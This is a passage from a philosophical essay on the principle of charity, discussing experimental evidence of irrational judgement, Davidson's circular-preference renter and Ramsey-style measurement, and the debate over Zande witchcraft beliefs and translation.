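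An observer has to assume a good deal of rationality in the student to recognise the error. It doesn't follow that a student who lacked most of that rationality would have no beliefs, which is a claim about what belief is and needs a separate argument.

Ernest Sosa points out that people can see well without meeting a superhuman standard, and this comparison with eyesight helps explain why the experiments do not show that people are generally irrational. Tversky and Kahneman used a similar comparison. Someone looking out over Yosemite Valley may judge the angles and distances between three landmarks in a way that fits no possible triangle, and still see the valley. Tversky and Kahneman said their work did not imply that people are inept, and that they had designed their problems to produce errors.

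They did think, however, that the incoherence went deep. The statistician Dennis Lindley had told them that inside every incoherent person there was a coherent one trying to get out, but they thought that the same mental processes produce both correct and incorrect judgements. This conflicts with the view that human reasoning is a logical system with occasional interference. It conflicts less with Ludwig's view that errors make sense only against a largely rational background, because that background can consist of judgements that mostly fit together, even if people reach them by resemblance and not by applying the rules of probability.

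Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people often overestimate the probability of whatever fits a stereotype or makes a good story, and that breaking the conjunction rule is only the most visible sign of this. In 1982 they asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group put the probability of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14 per cent on average. Another put the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47 per cent. In the card selection task, a different kind of problem, Stich reports that only five of 128 students gave the right answer. Systematic error may therefore affect much of what people think about uncertain events. Even so, the forecasters knew what Poland was and agreed that both events were improbable.

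### Five strengths of charity

The philosopher Paul Thagard and the psychologist Richard Nisbett asked how strongly social scientists should resist the conclusion that people are irrational. Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, distinguish five principles, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Do not assume from the start that people are irrational.
2. Do not favour the hypothesis that they are irrational before looking at the evidence.
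3. Do not call them irrational without an empirically supported account of what they are doing instead of following the norm.
4. Call them irrational only if the evidence is overwhelming.
5. Never call them irrational.

Thagard and Nisbett consider the first two too weak to be much use and the last two too strong. Whether people follow a norm is an empirical question, and a researcher who has ruled out one answer in advance may miss it and may have to invent excuses for every new failure. The philosopher Elliott Sober had argued that it is simpler to suppose that people reason by valid rules and sometimes suffer interference. Thagard and Nisbett reply that this is simpler only if errors are rare and unsystematic. They mention subjects who thought a hospital with 45 births a day was as likely as one with 15 to have an unusual proportion of boys, although large samples vary less. If people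 regularly ignore sample size, a theory that includes this habit is simpler than one that finds a new interference each time.

L. Jonathan Cohen argued that normal adults must be competent reasoners, however often they make mistakes, because norms of reasoning ultimately rest on ordinary people's intuitions. Thagard and Nisbett answer that statisticians have improved on those intuitions and can teach others to do so.

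They also object that the strong principles would prevent us from criticising and improving the way people reason. This is a good reason to hope the fifth principle is false, but it doesn't show that it is. The results of teaching are better evidence. If students make fewer errors after learning statistics, and come to regard their earlier answers as mistakes, it is hard to maintain that those answers were correct.

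The third principle requires the researcher to explain what the person was doing when she gave the answer, as well as to show that it was wrong. In the Linda problem, the students were judging by resemblance. The matching rankings are independent evidence for this, as is the fact that the error disappears when the description is missing. If students had chosen the second statement for no reason that anyone could discover, a researcher following this principle would have to suspend judgement. The evidence might by now satisfy the fourth principle too, so in practice the two principles differ mainly in how soon a researcher may draw the conclusion.

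Thagard and Nisbett's principle is a methodological rule about when researchers should attribute an error, and it sets no explicit limit on how many errors a believer could make. In practice, though, it probably imposes some limit, because an account of what someone is doing has to mention things she has noticed and conclusions she has drawn. For example, when researchers say that a student judged by resemblance, they credit her with knowing what feminists are typically like.

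### Minimal rationality

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak proposed that to have beliefs at all, a person must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences open to her, and must remove some of the inconsistencies in her beliefs. Dennett had asked what reason there could be to draw the line anywhere between making every valid inference and making none. Part of Cherniak's answer was that a finite mind could not make them all. Checking 100 independent beliefs for consistency by writing out every combination of true and false would require 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰. At a billion rows a second, this would take some forty trillion years.

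Cherniak did not require people to make any particular inference. He imagined people who find easy the inferences we find hard, and vice versa. Such a person might see at a glance that a long list of axioms implies a difficult theorem, yet struggle to infer "Linda is a bank teller" from "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist".

Ludwig's objection, from a 1994 paper with John Biro, is that such a person would lack the concepts involved, in this case "and". The objection works if the imagined people can't make the easy inference at all. It is weaker if they can make it slowly and with effort, as we might work through a long proof. They would then have the ability that Biro and Ludwig require, and would differ from us only in what they find difficult.

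Students who break the conjunction rule in the Linda problem seem to have an uneven grasp of the concept of probability rather than to lack it. Someone could still give the same reply as before, that the rule is one of the simplest about probability, so students who break it may lack the concept and therefore have no mistaken belief about what is probable. But Tversky and Kahneman found that people generally accept the rule when it is stated abstractly. They also found that most of the students noticed that one statement included the other, but did not see that this settled the matter. Of 58 students shown an argument from inclusion and an argument from resemblance, 65 per cent found the argument from resemblance more convincing. With the dice, 76 per cent of another group picked the argument from inclusion.

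### How incoherent is a wrong answer?

If belief requires only some degree of rationality, it would help to measure how far a person falls short of full rationality. There are several ways to do this for probabilities. Suppose a student has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.05 that Linda is a bank teller and 0.10 that she is a feminist bank teller. Suppose the student also treats her credence in a statement as the fair price of a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true, and is willing to buy or sell the bet at that price.

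A bookmaker can sell the student the bet on "feminist bank teller" for $0.10 and buy the bet on "bank teller" from her for $0.05, leaving her $0.05 down before either bet is settled.

| What Linda turns out to be | Bet she bought | Bet she sold | Total, including the $0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a bank teller | 0 | 0 | −$0.05 |
| A feminist bank teller | +$1 | −$1 | −$0.05 |
| A bank teller but not a feminist | 0 | −$1 | −$1.05 |

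She loses at least $0.05 whatever happens. This sure loss equals the gap between her two credences, so it roughly measures how incoherent they are. If she had given 0.05 and 0.90, she would lose at least $0.85. The measure works only if the stakes stay fixed, since doubling them would double the loss without making her any less rational. Someone whose preferences run in a circle can lose money in a similar way.

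A second method is to find the smallest change that would make her credences coherent. If her new credences are *x* for "bank teller" and *y* for "feminist bank teller", they are coherent when 0 ≤ *y* ≤ *x* ≤ 1. The nearest coherent pair is the one that minimizes (*x* − 0.05)² + (*y* − 0.10)². Since *y* starts out higher than *x*, the minimum occurs where they are equal, at 0.075, halfway between the original figures. Each credence moves by 0.025, so the distance between the old pair and the new one is √(0.025² + 0.025²), or about 0.035.

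The new pair of credences is coherent but rather odd. If the two are equal, the student gives no credence to Linda's being a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman noticed a similar problem in an experiment about words. Some students expected about 13 seven-letter words ending in "ing" in four pages of a novel, while others expected only about 5 with "n" as the second-last letter. But every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its second-last letter. Changing the ratio of the estimates by a factor of three would make them consistent. But the students surely knew of words like "present", and if they thought that half the words with "n" in that position did not end in "ing", the ratio would have to change sixfold.

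The same happens with Linda if we ask the student for a third credence. Suppose she gives 0.04 to "bank teller but not a feminist". Her credences in the two kinds of bank teller should add up to her credence in "bank teller", but they add up to 0.14 instead of 0.05. The bookmaker can now win exactly $0.09 from her, whatever is true of Linda. The nearest coherent credences are 0.08 for "bank teller", 0.07 for "feminist bank teller" and 0.01 for the third statement, at a distance of about 0.052. We have learned more about how the student's credences fit together, but answering another question has not made her less rational.

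A measure of this kind depends on which of a person's beliefs we include. We can't use it to determine how incoherent someone can be and still count as a believer, and we can apply it only after deciding what her words mean. If a customer had a gap of 0.85 between "feminist bank teller" and "bank teller", and equally large gaps for every other pair of this form, a bookmaker would have good reason to check what she meant by "and" before betting with her.

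## A chooser whose preferences run in a circle

A bookmaker could make money from someone whose preferences run in a circle, just as he could from the student who thought Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, gives the example of a man who wants to rent a house. A large one costs $1,000 a month, a medium-sized one $800 and a small one $600. He prefers the large house to the medium one, because the extra space is worth $200 to him, and he prefers the medium one to the small one for the same reason. But he also prefers the small house to the large one, because a difference of $400 is too much.

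His preferences are therefore not transitive. On a strict constitutive reading, transitivity is part of what preference is, so we must have misdescribed the renter. On the methodological reading, an interpreter should start by expecting transitive preferences, but the evidence can show that someone's are not.

### Losing money a penny at a time

Suppose the renter has the small house and would pay at least a penny to exchange any house for one he prefers. A letting agent offers him the medium house for the small one and a penny, and he accepts. He then pays her another penny to exchange the medium house for the large one. Since he prefers the small house to the large one, he pays a third penny to get the small one back. He now has the house he started with and three cents less, and the agent can repeat the same trades.

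This works only if his preferences stay the same and he treats every offer as a choice between two houses. Davidson imagines him saying that he prefers the small house to the large one only when there is no third option, and would take the large one if he could have any of the three. He would then refuse the third exchange because he knows the medium house is still available, having lost only two cents. Davidson admits that arguments from such losses rest on many questionable assumptions.

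Even when the scheme works, it shows only that circular preferences can be expensive. That is a reason not to have them, but it doesn't show that nobody can have them. If the renter went round the circle fifty times, the agent would have fairly good evidence that the renter's preferences were circular. A defender of the strict reading would have to say that the renter changed his mind before every exchange.

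### Davidson's experiments

Davidson studied choices like these in the laboratory before he wrote about radical interpretation. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) recalls that he became interested after reading an experiment by Mosteller and Nogee. They had assumed that people knew the true odds of their bets, and used the bets to calculate how much those people valued various sums of money. Other researchers had assumed that the value of money was proportional to the amount, and used the same sort of bets to calculate what odds people had in mind. Neither assumption had independent support.

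Ramsey's method needs neither assumption. The experimenter first looks for an event that the person considers as likely as not. Suppose she doesn't care which of these bets she has:

- $1,000 if it rains and a kick if it doesn't
- a kick if it rains and $1,000 if it doesn't

Let *p* be her degree of belief that it will rain, and let *u* be the value she places on an outcome. If the bets are equally good, then

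*p*·*u*($1,000) + (1 − *p*)·*u*(kick) = *p*·*u*(kick) + (1 − *p*)·*u*($1,000),

which simplifies to (2*p* − 1)(*u*($1,000) − *u*(kick)) = 0. Since she would rather have the money than the kick, *p* must be ½.

The experimenter can now use rain to measure values. Let the kick have value 0 and the $1,000 value 1. If she is indifferent between $300 for certain and either bet on rain, $300 has value ½. If she is indifferent between $100 for certain and a bet that gives her $300 if it rains and a kick if it doesn't, $100 has value ¼. The experimenter can use these values to measure her other degrees of belief. For example, if she is indifferent between $100 for certain and a bet that gives her $1,000 if a certain horse wins and a kick if it loses, she gives the horse one chance in four.

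The method works only if her preferences are consistent. If she preferred the large house to the medium one, the medium one to the small one, and the small one to the large one, we would need numbers such that *u*(large) > *u*(medium) > *u*(small) > *u*(large), which is impossible.

In the 1950s, Davidson, the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel tested whether people choose as Ramsey's theory requires. They found that the theory was more or less true over a very limited set of options. When it failed, they could usually think of an explanation other than inconsistent preferences. For example, someone who had chosen between A and B, and then between B and C, might not have regarded B as the same option both times. She might have thought a coin less likely to land heads after five throws than on the first, or misunderstood the instructions.

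Davidson also worried that answering the questions might change people's preferences. He and Merrill Carlsmith asked people to choose between every pair of options in a small set, and to repeat the task in several later sessions. The options were complicated enough that people could not remember their earlier answers, and no one received any winnings until the end. At first some choices ran in circles, but the circles gradually disappeared, and after six sessions everyone was close to perfectly consistent. Davidson then combined each person's choices from all the sessions and assumed that she really preferred whichever option in a pair she had chosen more often. On that assumption, there were almost no circles.

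He could not find a theory that explained this, and he gave up experimental psychology. He later said that experiments like these could test whether people obey decision theory, but that it was at least as plausible to assume that they do and treat the experiments as tests of how to measure preference. His work with Carlsmith had shown him how easy it is to interpret choices as consistent. An experimenter who sees circular preferences fade with practice may decide that they were only apparent and blame a lapse of attention.

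That interpretation is reasonable, but the experiment also gives some support to the methodological reading. Davidson had not expected the majority choices to be so consistent. If they had run in circles, and had done so more often with practice, he would have had much less reason to think that people had consistent underlying preferences. So he seems to have discovered by experiment whether people's preferences become transitive with practice.

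### Better evidence of circles

The psychologist Amos Tversky looked for circles that would not disappear so easily. A simple example shows how such a circle could arise.

| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | $5.00 | 30% |
| B | $4.50 | 35% |
| C | $4.00 | 40% |

Someone might ignore a difference of five percentage points in the chance of winning and choose the larger prize, so she takes A over B and B over C. But the difference between A and C is too large to ignore, so she takes C over A. In "Intransitivity of Preferences" (1969), Tversky reported that some people chose in circles among gambles of this general kind. This explanation of the circle also meets Thagard and Nisbett's demand for an account of what people are doing when they break a norm.

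Tversky's evidence was about how often people chose each gamble, and such evidence can be misleading. Suppose a woman ranks the gambles differently on three days:

| Day | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A | B | C |
| Tuesday | B | C | A |
| Wednesday | C | A | B |

She chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each on two days out of three. Her majority choices run in a circle, although her preferences are transitive every day. Michel Regenwetter and other psychologists have since raised this objection to the evidence for circular preferences, including Tversky's. They have argued that much of that evidence is compatible with preferences that change but are always transitive.

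If Tversky's critics are right, his study is weaker evidence of circular preferences than it first seemed. But both sides treat the existence of such preferences as a question to settle with experiments and statistics, which would make no sense if the concept of preference ruled them out.

### Changing the description of the options

An interpreter can always get rid of a circle by describing the options more finely. When the medium house is available, the renter might regard the large house as a different option from the large house on its own. Davidson discusses a similar move in connection with an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, who asked people in Jerusalem to make two choices:

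- between an even chance of $1,000 and $400 for certain
- between a one-in-ten chance of $1,000 and a one-in-five chance of $400

Almost everyone took the certain $400 in the first choice and the chance of $1,000 in the second. If winning nothing has value 0, the first choice implies that *u*($400) > ½*u*($1,000). The second implies that ⅒*u*($1,000) > ⅕*u*($400), and therefore that *u*($400) < ½*u*($1,000), which contradicts the first inequality.

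Tversky pointed out that the contradiction depends on treating "nothing" as the same outcome each time. Winning nothing may feel much worse to someone who turned down a certain $400 than to someone who was never offered it. If we give these outcomes different values, the contradiction disappears. But he added that, without some constraints, "the consequences can always be interpreted so as to satisfy the axioms".

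Davidson took this as support for his view that we have no clear idea what would show decision theory to be false. An alternative is to supply the constraints by letting an interpreter distinguish two outcomes only when there is other evidence that the person cares about the difference. Many people regret losing a sure thing, and a psychologist could check whether those who feel this most are the ones who make this pair of choices. The renter, however, has given no reason why the presence of a medium house should make the large one more attractive than the small one. If nothing else he says or does suggests that he cares about this, the finer description only protects the theory. Accepting that his preferences are circular would explain more, since he has told us how he weighs rent against space, which lets us predict each of his choices.

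### Davidson's comparison with length

The best argument for building transitivity into the concept of preference is Davidson's comparison with length. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. We also need a test for which of two rods is longer, such as laying them side by side and seeing which one sticks out. Together, the principle and the test imply that we will never find three rods where the first sticks out past the second, the second past the third, and the third past the first.

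Suppose we seem to find three such rods. We could deny that "longer than" is transitive, but then we could not assign lengths to the rods, since no three numbers are each larger than the next in a circle. We could reject the test, but then it would be unclear what we had meant by "longer". Or we could say that the rods are not rigid and change length when we move them. Davidson thinks it is a mistake to suppose we must choose one of these answers. In his view, transitivity and the test belong to a group of principles that partly define what a system of rigid objects is. Someone who denied that any such principles held would no longer be talking about length.

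Davidson holds that consistency and rationality play the same role for belief, desire and intention. He admits that the case of preference "is not as extreme", but he doubts that we can say what should convince us that a man preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, all at the same time.

This doubt is hard to share, because Davidson's own description of the renter is intelligible. We know what he likes about each house, we could predict which he would take from any pair, and we could help him by pointing out the circle. By contrast, we have very little idea what the three rods would look like. The comparison shows that no one can measure how much the renter values each house on a single scale, but it doesn't follow that he has no preferences. Similarly, Leeds can beat Derby, Derby beat Stoke and Stoke beat Leeds, even though these results don't put the teams in order.

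Davidson could reply that without a scale, we couldn't explain what the renter does when he weighs the houses against risks and everything else he cares about. This is a fair point if all his preferences are circular. But if only these three are, we can still compare his preference for the large house over the medium one with his preferences about food, work and holidays.

### Hempel's hypothesis

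The philosopher of science Carl Hempel thought that whether someone is rational is an empirical question. Davidson discusses his view with the example of Dora, who gets on a fun wheel. In Hempel's account, as Davidson presents it, a full explanation of her action would have three parts:

1. Dora wanted a ride and believed that getting on the wheel would give her one.
2. A rational person with this desire and this belief will, under suitable conditions, get on the wheel.
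3. Dora was rational at the time.

Hempel treated rationality as a trait that some people have and others lack, and that one person can have at some times and not others. So an explanation that appeals to someone's rationality can be false, just as one that appeals to their courage can.

Davidson objects that people who lack this trait still act for reasons. Their reasons may be bad, but we have to find out what they are before we can criticise them. So not every explanation of an action needs the third part. Hempel could say instead that Dora was rational only with respect to this desire and belief. But Davidson thinks we could test this only by seeing whether she gets on the wheel, so it would add nothing to the explanation.

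Hempel answered the charge of emptiness by pointing out that people often reason badly, ignore relevant information or fail to act on their reasons. Davidson agreed, but replied that nobody can state in advance, in terms an observer could check, when this will happen. He thought the real empirical content of an explanation lies in what we learn from it about the individual. If we learn that President Ford compromised on an energy bill to please the voters, we can predict a good deal about Ford but almost nothing about other people.

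Davidson seems to be right that we explain people's actions without first establishing that they are rational. We can explain why the renter took the large house over the medium one by saying that he wanted more space and thought $200 a fair price for it. But this explanation doesn't assume that his preferences are transitive either. A psychologist could test that separately, and might find that his preferences among houses are transitive when he is rested and circular when he is tired. So Hempel's approach works well for this norm. It is less promising for the general ability to act on one's beliefs and desires, because a subject who lacked that ability altogether would give the psychologist nothing to test.

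### Objections from naturalism and from science

David Papineau, a British philosopher, rejects the idea that norms help to determine what people believe. In his half of Papineau and Tanney's *Normativity and Judgement* (1999), he argues that we ought to reason in certain ways only because they help us reach the truth, and only when the truth matters morally or we want it. He gives the example of an elderly man who avoids evidence about his risk of cancer because he would rather stay cheerful. Papineau doubts that the man is doing anything wrong. But if having a belief partly consisted in being subject to norms for reaching the truth, the man would be breaking a norm that applies whatever he wants.

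One could say the same about preference. The renter ought to avoid circular preferences if he doesn't want to lose money to the letting agent, and if no such agent exists, he may have no reason to avoid them.

Papineau's example shows that the norms may not bind everyone, but the disputed thesis is that believers mostly conform to them. The elderly man probably does, and he even has a sensible reason for avoiding the evidence. Papineau's account of what gives beliefs their content is a greater threat to Davidson. Papineau thinks that natural selection has given beliefs the function of tracking particular conditions in the world, and that this function determines what each belief is about. If so, there could be a fact about what a very incoherent person believes, and a scientist might discover it without finding the person rational. Papineau doesn't try to prove this theory in the paper, and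 he presents his conclusion about norms as conditional on some theory of this kind.

Other philosophers object that the constitutive reading limits in advance what scientists can find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* discusses John Campbell, who follows David Hume in holding that, in principle, anything can cause anything, so any mental state could cause any other, however unreasonable the connection. Campbell supports this with cases in which a belief has irrational causes or effects, and Stich and Lisa Bortolotti use similar ones.

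According to the encyclopedia, these critics start with someone whose belief they have already identified, and forget to ask how they identified it. If people could be wrong about almost everything, an observer could explain any behaviour in countless ways. The renter who chooses the large house may want more space, but he may also hate space and think the large house is tiny, or want the small house and believe that signing a lease is how to refuse a house. We can dismiss the last two explanations only because we assume that he is mostly sensible. The encyclopedia concludes that people can be irrational in isolated cases but not most of the time.

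This is a good answer to anyone who infers from a few irrational beliefs that a mind could have only irrational ones. But it directly shows only that we could not *tell* what a mostly irrational person believed. To conclude that he believes nothing, we must also accept interpretationism, which Papineau and other naturalists deny.

### Which norms are constitutive?

Davidson himself gave up any suggestion that each norm is a separate condition on having attitudes. In the 1985 paper in which he introduced the renter, Davidson says that there is no definite list of basic principles of rationality. We understand a person's lapses against a background of rational thought and action, and different backgrounds can make different lapses intelligible. He still thinks that the principles of decision theory are everyone's own principles, in the sense that people generally think and act in accordance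 with them. But a person can go against them on occasion. (Davidson treats weakness of will in the same way, as a lapse from a norm the person shares.)

This version of the constitutive reading fits the renter much better, because he can have circular preferences about houses as long as most of his other attitudes make sense. It also allows for people's limited time and attention. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, someone in a hurry may have to neglect one norm to satisfy another. A person who ignores small differences between gambles saves a good deal of effort, and this habit may seldom lead to circular preferences.

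But the more norms a person can break, the harder it is to say what the constitutive reading rules out. No single experiment could refute it, since each tests only a few norms. Its defenders have to rely on the general arguments about interpretation and prediction.

Alex Worsnip has more recently proposed a condition that applies to each incoherent combination of attitudes. He holds that attitudes are incoherent together if part of what it is to have them is that anyone who has them all, and sees clearly that she does, will be disposed to give one up. Coherence therefore helps to determine whether someone has an attitude at all, but she can still be incoherent if she doesn't notice, or if she is disposed to change her mind when she does. Most people who discover that their preferences form a circle probably do feel that they have to give one up. The renter, however, sees the circle clearly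 and is content with it. On Worsnip's view, that is a reason to doubt that he has all three preferences in the simple form we first attributed to him, and to take seriously his remark that his preference depends on which other houses are available.

### What to do if the evidence keeps growing

An interpreter who keeps finding signs of irrationality can revise her account of the person's attitudes, withdraw it, or accept that the person is irrational. The readings recommend different responses.

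| What she finds | Each norm is constitutive | Only the overall pattern is constitutive | Charity is methodological |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few circular preferences | Revise | Accept, if no revision explains more | Accept, if no revision explains more |
| Circles in most preferences | Revise, then withdraw | Accept, if beliefs and actions still make sense together | Accept, if the evidence is good |
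| Failures in most beliefs, inferences and choices | Withdraw | Withdraw | Accept, if something else shows what the attitudes are |

The renter and Tversky's gamblers belong in the first row, where it seems better to accept the finding than to keep revising. Someone who insists on revising has to treat every circle as a change of mind or a difference between options, even when there is no other sign of either. This counts strongly against treating transitivity as a condition on having preferences. But it doesn't decide between the other two readings, because we would interpret a few circles the same way under either.

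They disagree about the last row. Suppose the renter signs the lease on the large house, moves his furniture into the small one, tells his friends that he lives in the medium one, and behaves like this in everything else he does. Someone who thinks the overall pattern is constitutive will say that he no longer has preferences about houses. On the methodological reading he may still have them, but an observer would need a way to discover them without making sense of what he says and does. If Papineau is right about what gives beliefs their content, there might be such a way. Until someone finds it, someone who accepts the methodological reading can only suspend judgement about what the renter wants.

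## Zande witchcraft and the charge of contradiction

The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard spent twenty months among the Azande of Central Africa and found what looked like a contradiction in their shared beliefs. They held that witches cause almost every death and that witchcraft passes from father to son. It seems to follow that if one man is a witch, so is every other man in his clan. The Azande did not accept that conclusion, and philosophers and anthropologists still disagree about why.

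### The second spear

*The Notion of Witchcraft explains Unfortunate Events*, a chapter of Evans-Pritchard's 1937 book on the Azande, gives the example of a granary that collapses on the people sitting under it. The Azande know that termites have eaten the supports and that the people were there to get out of the sun. But they also ask why the granary fell at that moment on those people, and they attribute to witchcraft what we would call a coincidence.

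The Azande call witchcraft the "second spear". When two hunters spear the same animal, they share the meat, and both count as having killed it. If an elephant kills a man, the elephant is the first spear and witchcraft is the second. When a granary collapses, a Zande doesn't see a witch push it over, and he understands how it fell as well as we do.

The Azande don't blame witchcraft for everything. They attribute a beginner's mistakes to incompetence and say witchcraft does not make people lie, steal or commit adultery. Evans-Pritchard only once heard someone offer it as an excuse for lying, and everyone present laughed at him.

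### The poison oracle

A sick man can consult the poison oracle to find out who is bewitching him. An operator pours poison into a fowl's beak while a questioner addresses the poison. According to the Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle*, which describes one of Evans-Pritchard's photographs, people did this away from their homes to keep it secret and to avoid pollution and witchcraft.

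*Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande* (French 2011) describes the Zande poison oracle. The poison, *benge*, is a red powder from a forest creeper, mixed with water and given to fowls. Some die at once and others are unharmed. The questioner might ask whether a certain neighbour is making him ill, and take the fowl's death to mean yes. A second test must confirm the answer by giving the opposite result, so in this case another fowl must survive. If both die or both survive, the verdict is invalid.

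The second test is a sensible precaution against poison that is too strong or too weak. Suppose that each fowl has the same chance *p* of dying, whatever the question. A valid "yes" requires the first fowl to die and the second to survive, which has a chance of *p*(1 − *p*). A valid "no" requires the reverse, which has the same chance. If *p* is 0.7, 21 per cent of consultations will give "yes", 21 per cent "no" and 58 per cent no valid verdict. So the second test removes any bias towards one answer, but a valid verdict is still no more reliable than a coin toss.

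A Zande could test the oracle by comparing many verdicts with what happened afterwards. But people consult the oracle privately, about one problem at a time, and nobody collects the results. When a verdict turns out to be wrong, they explain the failure by witchcraft, sorcery or a broken taboo. Evans-Pritchard thought that any argument against the oracle would support it once translated into Zande terms.

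### The inheritance argument

The Azande believe that witchcraft is a substance in a witch's body, which relatives can look for after death by opening the belly. Sons inherit it from their fathers and daughters from their mothers. French takes a numbered version of the argument about clans from the philosopher Richard Jennings. It has a single premise about inheritance, which needs splitting in two to make the argument clearly valid:

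1. A man is a witch if and only if he has witchcraft substance in his body.
2. If a man has the substance, so do all his sons.
3. A man has the substance only if his father had it.
4. All the men in a clan descend from one ancestor through the male line.
5. A certain man in the clan is a witch.
6. So every man in the clan is a witch.

By premise 3, the witch's father had the substance, and so did each father before him, back to the common ancestor. By premise 2, the substance passed down from that ancestor to every man now in the clan. Without premise 3, the argument would apply only to the witch's male descendants.

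The conclusion conflicts with other things the Azande believe, though it doesn't contradict itself. They accept that some post-mortems find no witchcraft substance. By the same reasoning, one such result would clear every man in the clan. So if one clansman's body contained the substance and another's did not, at least one premise would have to be false.

Evans-Pritchard wrote that "Azande see the sense of this argument but they do not accept its conclusions". He also wrote that they regard only a witch's close paternal kinsmen as witches in practice, and the whole clan only in theory. These remarks are hard to reconcile, because if the Azande regard the whole clan as witches in theory, they accept the conclusion but don't act on it.

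### Prelogical thought or bad translation?

The French philosopher Lucien Lévy-Bruhl argued in 1910 that the thought of what he called primitive peoples was "prelogical". Lukes (1967), in *Some problems about rationality*, explains that Lévy-Bruhl thought such people, unlike us, did not try above all else to avoid contradictions, though he did not think they reasoned at random. He also said that, given their premises, they reasoned as we do, and in his last notebooks he concluded that the mind has the same logical structure in every known society.

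Quine thought that reports of prelogical peoples came from bad translation. If a translator finds people accepting sentences of the form "p and not p", she should doubt her translation of "and" or "not" before she doubts their logic.

This is a good argument against someone who claims that a people regularly accept explicit contradictions. But the Azande accepted several separate claims without putting them together. They did not say that all the men in a clan were witches and that some were not, so retranslating "not" won't help, though retranslating "witch" might. If a Zande takes "Is he a witch?" to mean "Is he bewitching anyone now?", he can consistently say that a man has the substance and is not a witch.

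The Nuer, another people Evans-Pritchard studied, seem to contradict themselves more explicitly. They say that a twin *is* a bird, not merely like one. Evans-Pritchard explained that they associate both twins and birds with Spirit, their word for God, and so call both "people of the above". Once we know this, the statement no longer looks like a contradiction.

Thagard and Nisbett discuss another Nuer statement, which the philosopher John Kekes used against Quine. The Nuer say that the light seen over swamps is spirit, but deny that spirit is swamp light. Kekes takes "is" to mean identity, which would make this a contradiction because identity holds in both directions. But the Nuer's denial is evidence that they do not mean identity. We can say that ice is water and deny that water is ice without contradicting ourselves. Quine's advice to look for another translation seems right in this case.

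Thagard and Nisbett argue more persuasively against him that if a translator has learned the words for "and" and "not" from hundreds of ordinary conversations, one apparent contradiction about religion is not a strong reason to retranslate them. Quine noted that in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, but people need not believe everything that follows from what they say.

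### Winch's defence and the replies

The British philosopher Peter Winch defended the Azande in "Understanding a Primitive Society" (1964). Evans-Pritchard had said that witches, as the Azande conceive them, cannot exist. Winch objected that Evans-Pritchard was judging witchcraft by a scientific idea of reality, and that what counts as real depends on the language and practice in question. He also denied that the inheritance puzzle showed any fault in Zande thought, because the Azande do not use their ideas about witchcraft as a theory of the world. He argued that a European who presses those ideas to a contradiction misunderstands them.

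A later reply with the same title, *Understanding a Primitive Society*, grants that Evans-Pritchard could judge magic by scientific standards only if magic were a kind of science. But this shows only that Zande magic *may* have its own concept of reality, and we have to look at the practice to see whether it does.

Zande practice counts against Winch here. Evans-Pritchard reports that the Azande insist on proof that a kind of magic works before using it. A man who uses magic to avenge his brother expects it to kill someone, and he waits for a death that the oracle will attribute to it. He and the anthropologist agree about what it is for someone to die, even though they disagree about what caused the death. Winch's other point is stronger. It may well be a mistake to expect people to have worked out the consequences of an idea they use only to deal with particular misfortunes.

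The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued in 1962 that any explanation of why a society accepts certain standards of rationality must begin with the fact that those standards *are* rational. He concluded that we cannot explain what people do without using our own norms. Winch replied that being rational means conforming to norms, and that what counts as conforming varies between societies.

Lukes, a British social theorist, answered that some criteria of rationality depend on context but others apply to beliefs everywhere. He argued that we could never know that a society's criteria were entirely different from ours, because we can understand its language only if we share a common reality with its speakers. He also claimed that we cannot even conceive what it would be for Winch to be right. His argument supports the claim about what we could know, but not this stronger one. Like Davidson's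 argument about Kurt, it leaves open whether there could be people we cannot interpret.

Ernest Gellner, an anthropologist and philosopher, thought approaches like Winch's were too generous. If anthropologists always look for a context in which a belief makes sense, their method guarantees that they will never find a society with absurd beliefs. They may then think they have discovered that no such society exists. They will also overlook cases where an absurdity has a social function.

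Gellner's example, which Thagard and Nisbett report, is the *agurram*, a person of special religious status among the Berbers of central Morocco. The Berbers believe that God selects these people. In fact, the tribesmen who use their services select them, and Gellner argues that the institution works only if people attribute qualities to an *agurram* that he does not have. An interpreter who tried to make the belief true might translate "selected by God" as "selected by us". She would then miss that the status carries authority because people think it comes from God.

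Gellner is right that this translation would misdescribe the society. But his example is mainly a problem for interpreters who want the beliefs they attribute to be true. The tribesmen can consistently believe that God chooses an *agurram*, even if they are wrong. They would contradict themselves only if they also believed that God had no part in the choice. Someone who knows that his neighbours made the choice can still think that God guided them.

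### The bridgehead

Lukes and the British philosopher Martin Hollis argued that an anthropologist must start from a "bridgehead" of beliefs and inferences that she shares with the people she is studying. French explains that this bridgehead consists of everyday beliefs about observable things, connected by ordinary logic. Once she can translate "The granary has fallen" and "Termites ate the supports", the anthropologist can begin to ask about witchcraft.

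Evans-Pritchard could report strange Zande beliefs about the granary because he and the Azande agreed about termites, shade and injuries. Dresner (2011), in *The Principle of Charity and Intercultural Communication*, uses the same idea to answer the charge that charity is a form of intellectual imperialism. Charity requires agreement about ordinary matters, which leaves room for deep disagreement about religion or ethics.

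The sociologists Barry Barnes and David Bloor denied that any such bridgehead is necessary. They held that even simple beliefs about what people observe can vary greatly between cultures, and that logic is a set of conventions that scholars learn. They found it ironic that philosophers look to logicians for fixed limits on rational thought when logicians agree about so little.

One point in their favour is that children learn their first language without translating it from another. An anthropologist could learn Zande in the same way, and Evans-Pritchard says that he came to apply ideas about witchcraft as spontaneously as the Azande did. But a child learns the word for "granary" only because she and her parents notice the same buildings and respond to them in similar ways. Learning by immersion therefore shows that the anthropologist can start without a list of shared sentences, but not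 that she could learn the language if she and her teachers noticed none of the same things.

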